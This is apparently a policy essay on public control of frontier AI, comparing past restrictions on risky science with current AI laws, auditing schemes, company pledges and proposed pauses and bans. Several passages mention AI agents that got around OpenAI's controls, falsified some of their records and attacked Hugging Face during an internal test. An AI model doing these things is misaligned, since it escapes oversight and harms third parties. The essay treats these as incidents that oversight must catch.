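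The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could do serious harm to society. They include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. A single independent body must review any experiment that might fall into one of these categories before an agency can fund it. The reviewers are officials and experts, who must publish a report each year and may check up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules did not apply to them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

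Reactions to the policy differ widely. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes a ban that would cover the bird flu experiments. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

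The pause has affected research that seems much less dangerous than the bird flu experiments. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half were related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The projects stay suspended until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November, and a week later Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still described the research as paused.

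The public controls this policy indirectly. Voters elect the president, and each president can change the policy without a new law. Universities are encouraged, but not required, to put local residents on their review panels. The policy must be reviewed at least every four years, but it is unclear what evidence would lead officials to relax it. Researchers were able to test the danger of recombinant DNA with a mouse virus, but for a virus that might spread between people, the most informative experiment could be the one critics want to prevent.

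### What carries over to frontier AI

| Question | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear weapons | More dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm? | Scientists in the field, then the mayor and residents of Cambridge | Scientists on the project, then people worried about fallout | Other scientists, especially after laboratory accidents |
| Who decided? | Scientists and NIH; in Cambridge, the elected council | Presidents and a small circle of officials; the Senate approved the test ban | The White House and funding agencies |
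| What did the public control? | Whether and how laboratories in one city could do the work | Very little, apart from political pressure over tests | Federal funding, indirectly through elections |
| What did people learn? | Common experiments were safer than many had feared | Fallout could spread much further than expected | Secure laboratories have accidents; the value of the research is still disputed |
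| Was the restriction revised? | Yes, NIH relaxed it as evidence came in | The test ban still allows underground tests | Yes, several times, often without better evidence about the risk |

Frontier AI is harder to control than most of this research was because private companies own it. NIH could impose rules on scientists because it paid for their work, and the 2026 pathogen policy still relies mainly on federal money. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all the dangerous research, including privately funded work, would require a new law. AI companies pay for most of their own research, so the Cambridge ordinance is a better precedent than the NIH guidelines. But a city can regulate only what happens within its borders, so a company could train its model elsewhere. The scientists who paused in 1974 risked delays to their research, whereas an AI company that pauses may lose customers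 and investors to its rivals.

The small number of frontier AI developers would make it easier for them to agree to a pause. Only three governments negotiated the nuclear test ban, and relatively few laboratories could splice genes when scientists called for a moratorium in 1974. But such an agreement doesn't bind those who stay out of it. France and China kept testing, and cheaper computing will probably increase the number of AI developers.

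AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials. Bacteria copy themselves, but the scientists at Asilomar could require strains that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. A stolen model runs on any sufficiently powerful computer, and nobody has found an equally reliable way to stop it from working there. Governments can also monitor the companies that make DNA to order, which gives them some control over pathogens. From July 2027, American researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. Suppliers can check each new sequence because the buyer has to order it, but a developer has no similar checkpoint once someone has downloaded its model, since that person needs nothing more from the developer.

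The speed of AI progress may be the hardest difference to deal with. The test ban came more than nine years after the accident at Bikini, and the Cambridge council took seven months to get from its first vote to an ordinance. The experiments under discussion in Cambridge changed little in those seven months, but at the four-month doubling rate, the length of tasks that AI can do would more than triple. A moratorium like the one in Cambridge would give a review board time to study AI only if it also stopped companies from training more capable models in the meantime.

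Outsiders would also find it harder to measure the danger from AI. Anyone with the right equipment could find strontium-90 in a child's tooth, but Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI reported it. A citizens' board on AI would therefore need a right to see companies' test results and incident records. The Cambridge board didn't need such a right because much of the science was already public.

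## What can public authorities see and stop today?

A citizens' board that wanted to review AI as the Cambridge board reviewed recombinant DNA research would need access to AI companies' records. The European Commission has had the power to demand such records since August 2026, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make companies report part of what they know. Of these authorities, only the Commission can require a company to withdraw a model, and only from the European market.

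The table covers the main rules in force or enacted by December 2026.

| Rule | What the authority learns | When | Can it stop a model? | Highest penalty | Who answers to voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents; it can also run its own tests | A notice that may arrive during training; the rest mostly from release | Yes, within the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, through the European Parliament |
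| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety policies, summaries of risks from internal use, critical incidents | Every three months during internal use; at release; within 15 days of discovering an incident | No | $1 million per violation | The governor and an elected attorney general |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028 and 2029) | Who the auditors are, how they work and who funds them | Whenever a company chooses to hire one | No | An auditor can lose its official status | The governor |
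| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53, plus who owns the company | Ownership before development in the state; incidents within 72 hours | Only for missing paperwork | $1 million, then $3 million | The governor and an elected attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit | Incidents within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million | The governor and an elected attorney general |
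| White House Accord (September 2026) | What companies agree to share | When companies agree to share it | No | None | The president |

### What the European Commission can do

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies book computing power well in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends, but the developer does not need the Commission's permission to continue.

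These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can first request information from a company. Its AI Office must state what it wants to know, why, and by when, and the Commission can fine the company for a misleading answer. Without these requests, the Commission would depend on what companies choose to put in their own reports. If the information is not enough, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code.

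Under the Act, the Commission can then request that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company if it refuses. The fine could reach €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

This is the strongest power in the table, but the Commission would have trouble using it against an irreversible harm. The Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack could therefore fall outside the Act if the models were still unreleased. A company that withdraws a model from Europe can keep using it in California. If the company has published the weights, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

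Voters also control the Commission only indirectly. The European Parliament can dismiss all the commissioners together by a two-thirds vote, but that is a poor way to object to a decision about one model. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the EU requires disclosure directly to regulators, whereas California makes companies publish much of it. The EU's approach therefore lets officials see more than California's does, but leaves voters with less to read.

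### California lets developers set their own thresholds

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires each of these large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does if so. The developer must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not.

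The legislature set the amount of computing that brings a developer under the law, but each developer chooses the level of danger at which it must act. The promises in a developer's framework are legally binding until it changes them, which it can do if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the promises are binding, lawyers have a reason to keep them modest so that the developer is less likely to violate them.

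A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of tasks that AI can do grows by about two thirds in three months.

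Incident reports and the summaries of internal risk are confidential. Starting in 2027, voters will get a yearly report on incidents with the companies' names removed. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a security fault could help an attacker. But a voter who reads that "a developer" had four incidents cannot tell which company to worry about, or whether the state responded well.

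The law's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most near misses. It covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

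OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the Medicare break-in, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and falsified some of their records, but lawyers could dispute whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Morone and Woodhouse found that regulators learned a good deal from bearable accidents, which SB 53's definition of a reportable incident mostly leaves out.

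Officials can also get information from the companies' own employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or federal authorities. These reports matter because an official who reads only the company's summary cannot know what the company left out.

A slightly stronger version of the law would have required developers to undergo independent audits from 2030 and let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed both provisions, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes to the coverage every year, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

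SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, could not now pass an ordinance like the one Cambridge adopted in 1977 for recombinant DNA research. A single standard is easier for companies to follow, but it prevents the kind of local lawmaking that gave the public the most control over that research.

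### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. That period starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so a company cannot delay its report until it finishes investigating, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. But the act defines a critical incident the same way California does, so the shorter deadline applies to the same narrow set of events.

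The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the text published by the New York State Senate, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Nothing in the clause lets officials refuse a filing because the model is dangerous, even though the requirement resembles a licence. A company that failed to file would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the attorney general could also sue it.

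The version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments with the legislature that removed this ban. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

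The more promising part of the act is the new office it creates in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that this office can write regulations, including rules that require more reports after an incident. It could therefore learn more about a failure without waiting for the legislature to pass another law. Thierer complained that officials rarely update old rules, but this office at least has the power to do so.

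Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as largely modelled on the Californian and New York laws, but with a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law also sets rules for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, official summary, 2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Whistleblower protections start in January 2027, but companies do not need a safety framework or an audit until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). At the four-month doubling rate, four and a half doublings would occur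 between the signing and the date audits become mandatory.

The penalties in all three states are small for companies of this size. California's highest fine for one violation would not cover two days of OpenAI's search of its old records, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Companies may still obey because a public lawsuit would embarrass them or alarm investors. But only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a resident who thinks a company has lied about its risks cannot seek them if the attorney general decides not to. SB 53 does let employees who work on the most serious risks sue a company that punishes them for reporting a danger.

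Most of these duties are the kind of process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend as a first step. Officials may not learn enough from them, because the companies select most of the evidence and the rules rarely cover near misses.

### Who checks the checkers?

In September 2026, California became the first American state to set up a system for approving outside organisations that assess AI. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for these "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows the company under assessment to pay the assessor if the payment does not depend on the result. A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with the state's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

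Neither law makes any developer hire an auditor, and this is explicit in SB 813. Legislators had already removed the audit duty from SB 53, so California will approve auditors whom no frontier developer has to use. Illinois will require developers to use auditors but so far has no comparable system for approving them. A company that operates in both states might satisfy the Illinois requirement by voluntarily hiring an auditor that California has approved.

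The idea behind SB 813 resembles a proposal by the policy researcher Dean Ball. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Ball would let several government-authorised private bodies compete to oversee developers. A company that opted in and met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which also sponsored the California bill.

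Competition between private overseers could improve their methods, but companies might choose the most lenient one. Ball acknowledges this danger of a "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards, including government supervision of the overseers. California kept the voluntary approach but left out the protection from lawsuits. A court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit is not conclusive. This avoids giving companies legal protection in return for a lenient audit, but it also gives them less reason to be audited.

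Some laws cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. In 2024, developers began to improve models by training them further to reason through problems, and Ball writes that many existing thresholds would have missed the resulting models. California and New York now count this further training towards a model's total computing. Ball would rather regulate the companies themselves, including all their models and internal practices. Regulators could then examine how a company runs its tests even when none of its models exceeds the threshold.

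### Washington relies on agreement

The United States government has no general power to approve frontier models. Executive Order 14409 rejects mandatory licensing, and Congress has not passed a law requiring it. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some models before release because their developers have agreed to the testing.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip company Nvidia signed it with President Trump. AP reports that it leaves room for future regulation but mostly concerns voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. By signing, the companies publicly accepted that outsiders should check their work, but a company that ended those outside checks next year would break its promise to the president without breaking any law.

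Two weeks before the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes Trump's claim that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". This is partly true, since breaking into a computer is a federal crime and regulators can investigate a company that deceives its customers. But these powers mostly apply after wrongdoing, and prosecutors may struggle to show criminal intent when no human told an AI agent to break in. Several bills would let federal officials suspend dangerous AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but none has become law.

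The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, American officials would lose most of the reports they have just gained the right to receive.

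### What a company promises, it can take back

Where the law leaves gaps, companies have made promises. Anthropic published the best known, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became capable enough to need stronger safeguards before they were ready.

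Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic now publishes plans for improving safety and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones may end up with the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. But if every company adopted the new rule and paused only when it was well ahead, the rule would never make two rivals pause together, because at most one company can be well ahead of all the others at any time. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, the rule would not make any of them pause.

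Whichever argument is better, the decision belonged to Anthropic. No authority had to approve the change, and voters who had relied on the old pledge could not prevent it. A company's promise to pause is a useful supplement to public oversight, but the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive.

The pledges of September 2026 have the same weakness. The news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged to match Amodei's promise of permanent access for outside evaluators at OpenAI. Evaluators who work inside a company every day could notice much more than a yearly auditor. They might have connected the message board that one OpenAI team saw in May with the alarm that went off in June.

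But no law determines who these evaluators are, so a company can choose them and end their access if it dislikes what they find. It also decides what level of danger they should look for, unless the evaluators can insist on their own. METR's investigators already worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them, and an evaluator based permanently at Anthropic or OpenAI would have more to lose from writing one.

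Nuclear power offers a different model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant. The Commission hires them and decides when they leave, and it can order a plant to shut down. Embedded AI evaluators would be part of democratic oversight in this sense only if a public body appointed them, protected their access and could act on what they report.

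In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a proposal for federal legislation, OpenAI writes that decisions about managing frontier risks should be made "through representative government" and that no single company should decide how fast AI develops. The proposal would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent and require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would also certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine how companies use their models internally and how much AI is speeding up its own development.

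In the same document, OpenAI proposes that CAISI have the power to recommend changes but "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

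These positions can be reconciled. Elected representatives could write the rules and leave each release decision to the developer, as they do with most products. OpenAI also has a point that a new agency should build expertise before taking on more power, since an incompetent veto could do harm. But under this proposal, the government could conclude that a model was likely to cause a catastrophe and still have no power to prevent its release unless Congress passed an emergency law in time.

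Under the proposal, companies would also report critical incidents "involving deployed models". OpenAI published the proposal about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Read literally, the reporting duty might not cover a similar attack by an unreleased model.

### Following one model through the law

Suppose an American company decides in January 2028 to build a new frontier model. It trains the model from March to July, uses it internally from August, and releases it in November. By then, all the laws in the table will apply except the Californian register of auditors.

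In January, the company must have its safety framework on its website. If it plans to develop any part of the model in New York, it must also have filed its ownership statement there. Once it knows the model will pass the European threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. None of these duties requires an official to agree that the training is safe.

Training begins in March. The Commission may know that the model is coming, but no authority in the table can order the company to stop. In August, company staff start using the model for internal research. The states will receive summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this work, perhaps starting in November. An official who finds a summary alarming can pass it to other agencies and ask questions, but cannot order the company to switch the model off.

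The company publishes its risk assessments on release day, possibly in the same hour as the model, so the public has no time to read them before the release. From that day, the Commission can test the model and require the company to withdraw it from Europe. If the company has released the weights, people may have downloaded thousands of copies before the Commission first writes to the company.

If something then goes badly wrong, New York and Illinois should hear about it within 72 hours and California within 15 days. An attorney general could sue if the company had violated its own framework or hidden the incident. The fine would be at most a few million dollars per violation, and a court would have to be able to collect it.

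## How would a pause, a licence or a ban work, and could it be revised?

No authority in the United States or the European Union has clear legal power to stop a company from training a frontier model. Legislators and campaigners have proposed several ways to create that power. A pause, or moratorium, would halt training for a time. A licence would let a company train a model once it had met certain conditions, and a ban would forbid training until a legislature repealed it.

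How well a pause, a licence or a ban works depends on what triggers it, what it covers, who enforces it and how it ends. A restriction that ends too easily may lapse just as the danger arrives, but one with no workable way to end it could become a lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026. The bill combines a pause, a licence and a ban, and would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to run all three.

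The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the safety rules the bill requires.

Licensing would follow. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. An official who read an alarming risk summary could then act on it, which the state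 laws do not allow.

The ban on superintelligence proposed by Sanders and Casar has no end date, and they changed its definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, included any system that could match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which today's best models might already do. The version they introduced on 23 September covers a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the announcement reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

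Company decision makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that would force a company to dissolve.

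These penalties partly answer Shavell's point that a company has too little to lose from a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because executives would be risking their own freedom. But they could also discourage testing. In criminal law, people are usually reckless only if they knew about a risk and ignored it, so a manager who never ordered a test might be safer from prosecution than one who did. Unless the law protected people who looked for dangerous abilities and reported them promptly, it could leave the department knowing less.

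### What would the threshold cover?

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The pause would therefore also cover models well behind the frontier, including some that people have used for years.

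Companies could apparently keep offering models they had already released, but not modify them. Read literally, this would stop them from retraining a model to fix a newly discovered fault. A pause needs an exception for repairs, and someone to check that a repair does not also make the model more capable.

A low threshold is also hard to enforce. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, and a thousand would take nine or ten months. A developer could hide a thousand chips because they use only about as much electricity as a large office building. A run of 10^27 operations over five months would be much harder to hide, because it would take about 190,000 chips and as much power as about 200,000 American homes.

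The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, but the right direction is not obvious. As methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the amount needed was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that once took 10^25 operations to train would take an eighth as many two years later. A secretary who wanted to keep covering the same abilities would lower the threshold, and so watch more and smaller developers, while one who cared only about the strongest models would raise it. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year.

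### From a pause to a permanent ban

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The traits include deceiving humans, evading a shutdown command, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. One trait would be enough, and the ban would apply to anyone who builds, possesses or funds such a system.

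Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that one trait listed in the bill is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use.

The pause would end once the department had its staff and its rules. Companies could then apply for approval again, but a model with a listed trait would remain illegal until Congress changed the law or the developer removed the trait. The sponsors want the department to supervise such removals. But a model that writes good software can probably help with AI research too, so removing its ability to help with research might take away much of what customers pay for. For the strongest models, the temporary pause could be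 followed immediately by a lasting ban.

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought some Republicans might support it. According to Reason, METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because researchers were using AI. The September bill does not define recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar described it as AI building more advanced versions of itself without human input. A company could get around that definition by having an employee approve every step without reading it. A workable rule would have to specify what the employee must check and require records that an inspector could examine.

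One weakness of the pause is that it would end when the department was ready, whether or not anybody had learned how to make advanced AI safe. The president would appoint the department's secretary, so an administration that disliked the pause could hire quickly, write weak rules and end it within months. One that liked the pause could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty so that the department was never fully staffed. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would probably choose a secretary who wanted to end the pause quickly.

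The president is unlikely to sign the bill. Some employees of leading AI companies support it, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and one of the bill's House sponsors, Yassamin Ansari, called for a pause and a ban to be the party's top priority from the first day. All pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. They would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

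### Other triggers and other endings

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is one of dozens of bills that members of Congress have introduced to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

Sanders had already proposed stopping the construction of new AI data centres, in a bill that the U.S. Senate (2026) published in March. Construction would resume only after Congress had passed laws on AI safety review, protection for workers and the environment, and local consent, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. This rule would be easier to enforce than a limit on training because building sites are easy to find. But it would still let companies train more dangerous models in existing data centres, and it would block new data centres that might only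 be used for low-risk work such as translating documents.

A bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have the government test models before choosing permanent rules. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations (text published by the U.S. Congress). The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on the test results (passage quoted by congress.wiki). This is close to Wildavsky's preference for learning from trials, except that the government would organise them.

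In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill, but a backbencher's bill seldom becomes law unless the government gives it parliamentary time.

Two open letters propose different ways to end a restriction. The 2023 letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Statement on Superintelligence asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public accepted its development. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the statement in October 2025. The text of Senator Sanders's data-centre bill released by his office quotes both letters.

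| Proposal | What triggers it | What it would stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's pause | 10^25 operations | Training, modification and first release | New federal department | The department has staff and rules |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence, or one precursor trait | Development, possession, funding and use | New federal department and the courts | Another act of Congress |
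| Sanders's data-centre bill | Large AI data centres | Construction and upgrades | Federal government | Congress passes the other laws it asks for |
| Hawley's testing bill | More than 10^26 operations | Avoiding federal tests | Department of Energy | Congress adopts a permanent system |
| 2023 open letter | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training | Companies, or governments if companies refused | At least six months pass |
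| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Development | Left open | Scientific consensus and public support |

A fixed date is the easiest of these endings to check, but it can arrive before the danger has passed. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence come closest to testing whether the danger has passed, but they are the hardest to measure.

### How would anyone know when to lift a ban?

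The Statement requires both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" before the prohibition is lifted. Either scientists or the public could therefore keep the prohibition in place if they remained unconvinced.

The simplest way to measure scientific consensus is a survey. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. By any definition, this is not a consensus that the technology is safe. A law could set a standard, for example that nine in ten researchers must put the chance of losing control below one in ten thousand. But the answers would still be opinions, some researchers would own shares in AI companies, and whoever chose the sample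 could influence the result.

A better test would start with a safety case, the developer's structured, evidence-based argument that people could keep control of the system. Independent teams would earn money for every serious flaw they found in that argument, and a panel of scientists with no financial stake would then publish the remaining objections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly states how confident scientists are in each of its findings.

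Nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds one, so evidence that it can be controlled would have to come from theory and from weaker systems. Developers might never meet the condition for lifting the ban, and critics see this as a permanent ban presented as a conditional one. Supporters can answer that the ban should stay if nobody can show how to control such a system.

Establishing public support requires a vote or something close to it, and a vote measures opinion only on the question on the ballot. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres in November 2026 and passed about 33 that restricted them. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results provide little evidence of their views on superintelligence.

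One option would be to copy Sweden, where parliament can change the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. If legislators voted to lift a ban on superintelligence, citizens could vote them out before the decision took effect. The election would measure public support in only one country. The Statement does not specify whose support counts, although people everywhere would bear the risk.

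### Restrictions that produce evidence

The American legal scholar Matthew Wansley argued in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) that agencies tend to miss their best chance to regulate a new technology. They need a lot of evidence to justify a rule, and by the time they have it, the young industry has enough political influence to defeat them. Wansley proposed that agencies impose a moratorium early and use the time to organise experiments, whose results would determine the permanent rule.

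A moratorium also gives a company a reason to help produce evidence about its product, because the company has to wait for the results before it can sell. Without a moratorium, the company gains when the evidence stays unclear.

A pause without experiments can leave the uncertainty unresolved, as happened in New York with fracking, a way of extracting gas by fracturing rock. The state put large-scale fracking on hold in 2008 and spent six years reviewing studies from elsewhere. In December 2014 its health commissioner still found too much uncertainty about the effects on health, so the governor's administration announced a ban, which the legislature wrote into law in 2020. Pennsylvania had meanwhile allowed thousands of wells, in effect testing the safety of fracking on its own residents.

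An agency could let companies train frontier models in a few isolated data centres, with inspectors present and the same tests for every model. Researchers could learn a good deal from this about hacking or attempts to escape. But this makes sense only if a small trial cannot itself cause the full, irreversible loss.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described a different design in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits in advance to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. In one of his examples, the ability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the developer must make sure users cannot easily get such help.

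People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can agree on a rule like this, because it places little burden on developers unless the ability appears. It also has a clear end, because the developer can go ahead once the protections work. But the rule depends on testing that finds the ability in time. Suppose a company tests its models every four months and the ability can double in that period. The rule must then take effect at half the dangerous level. If progress is twice as fast, the ability can quadruple between tests, and the rule must take effect at a quarter of that level.

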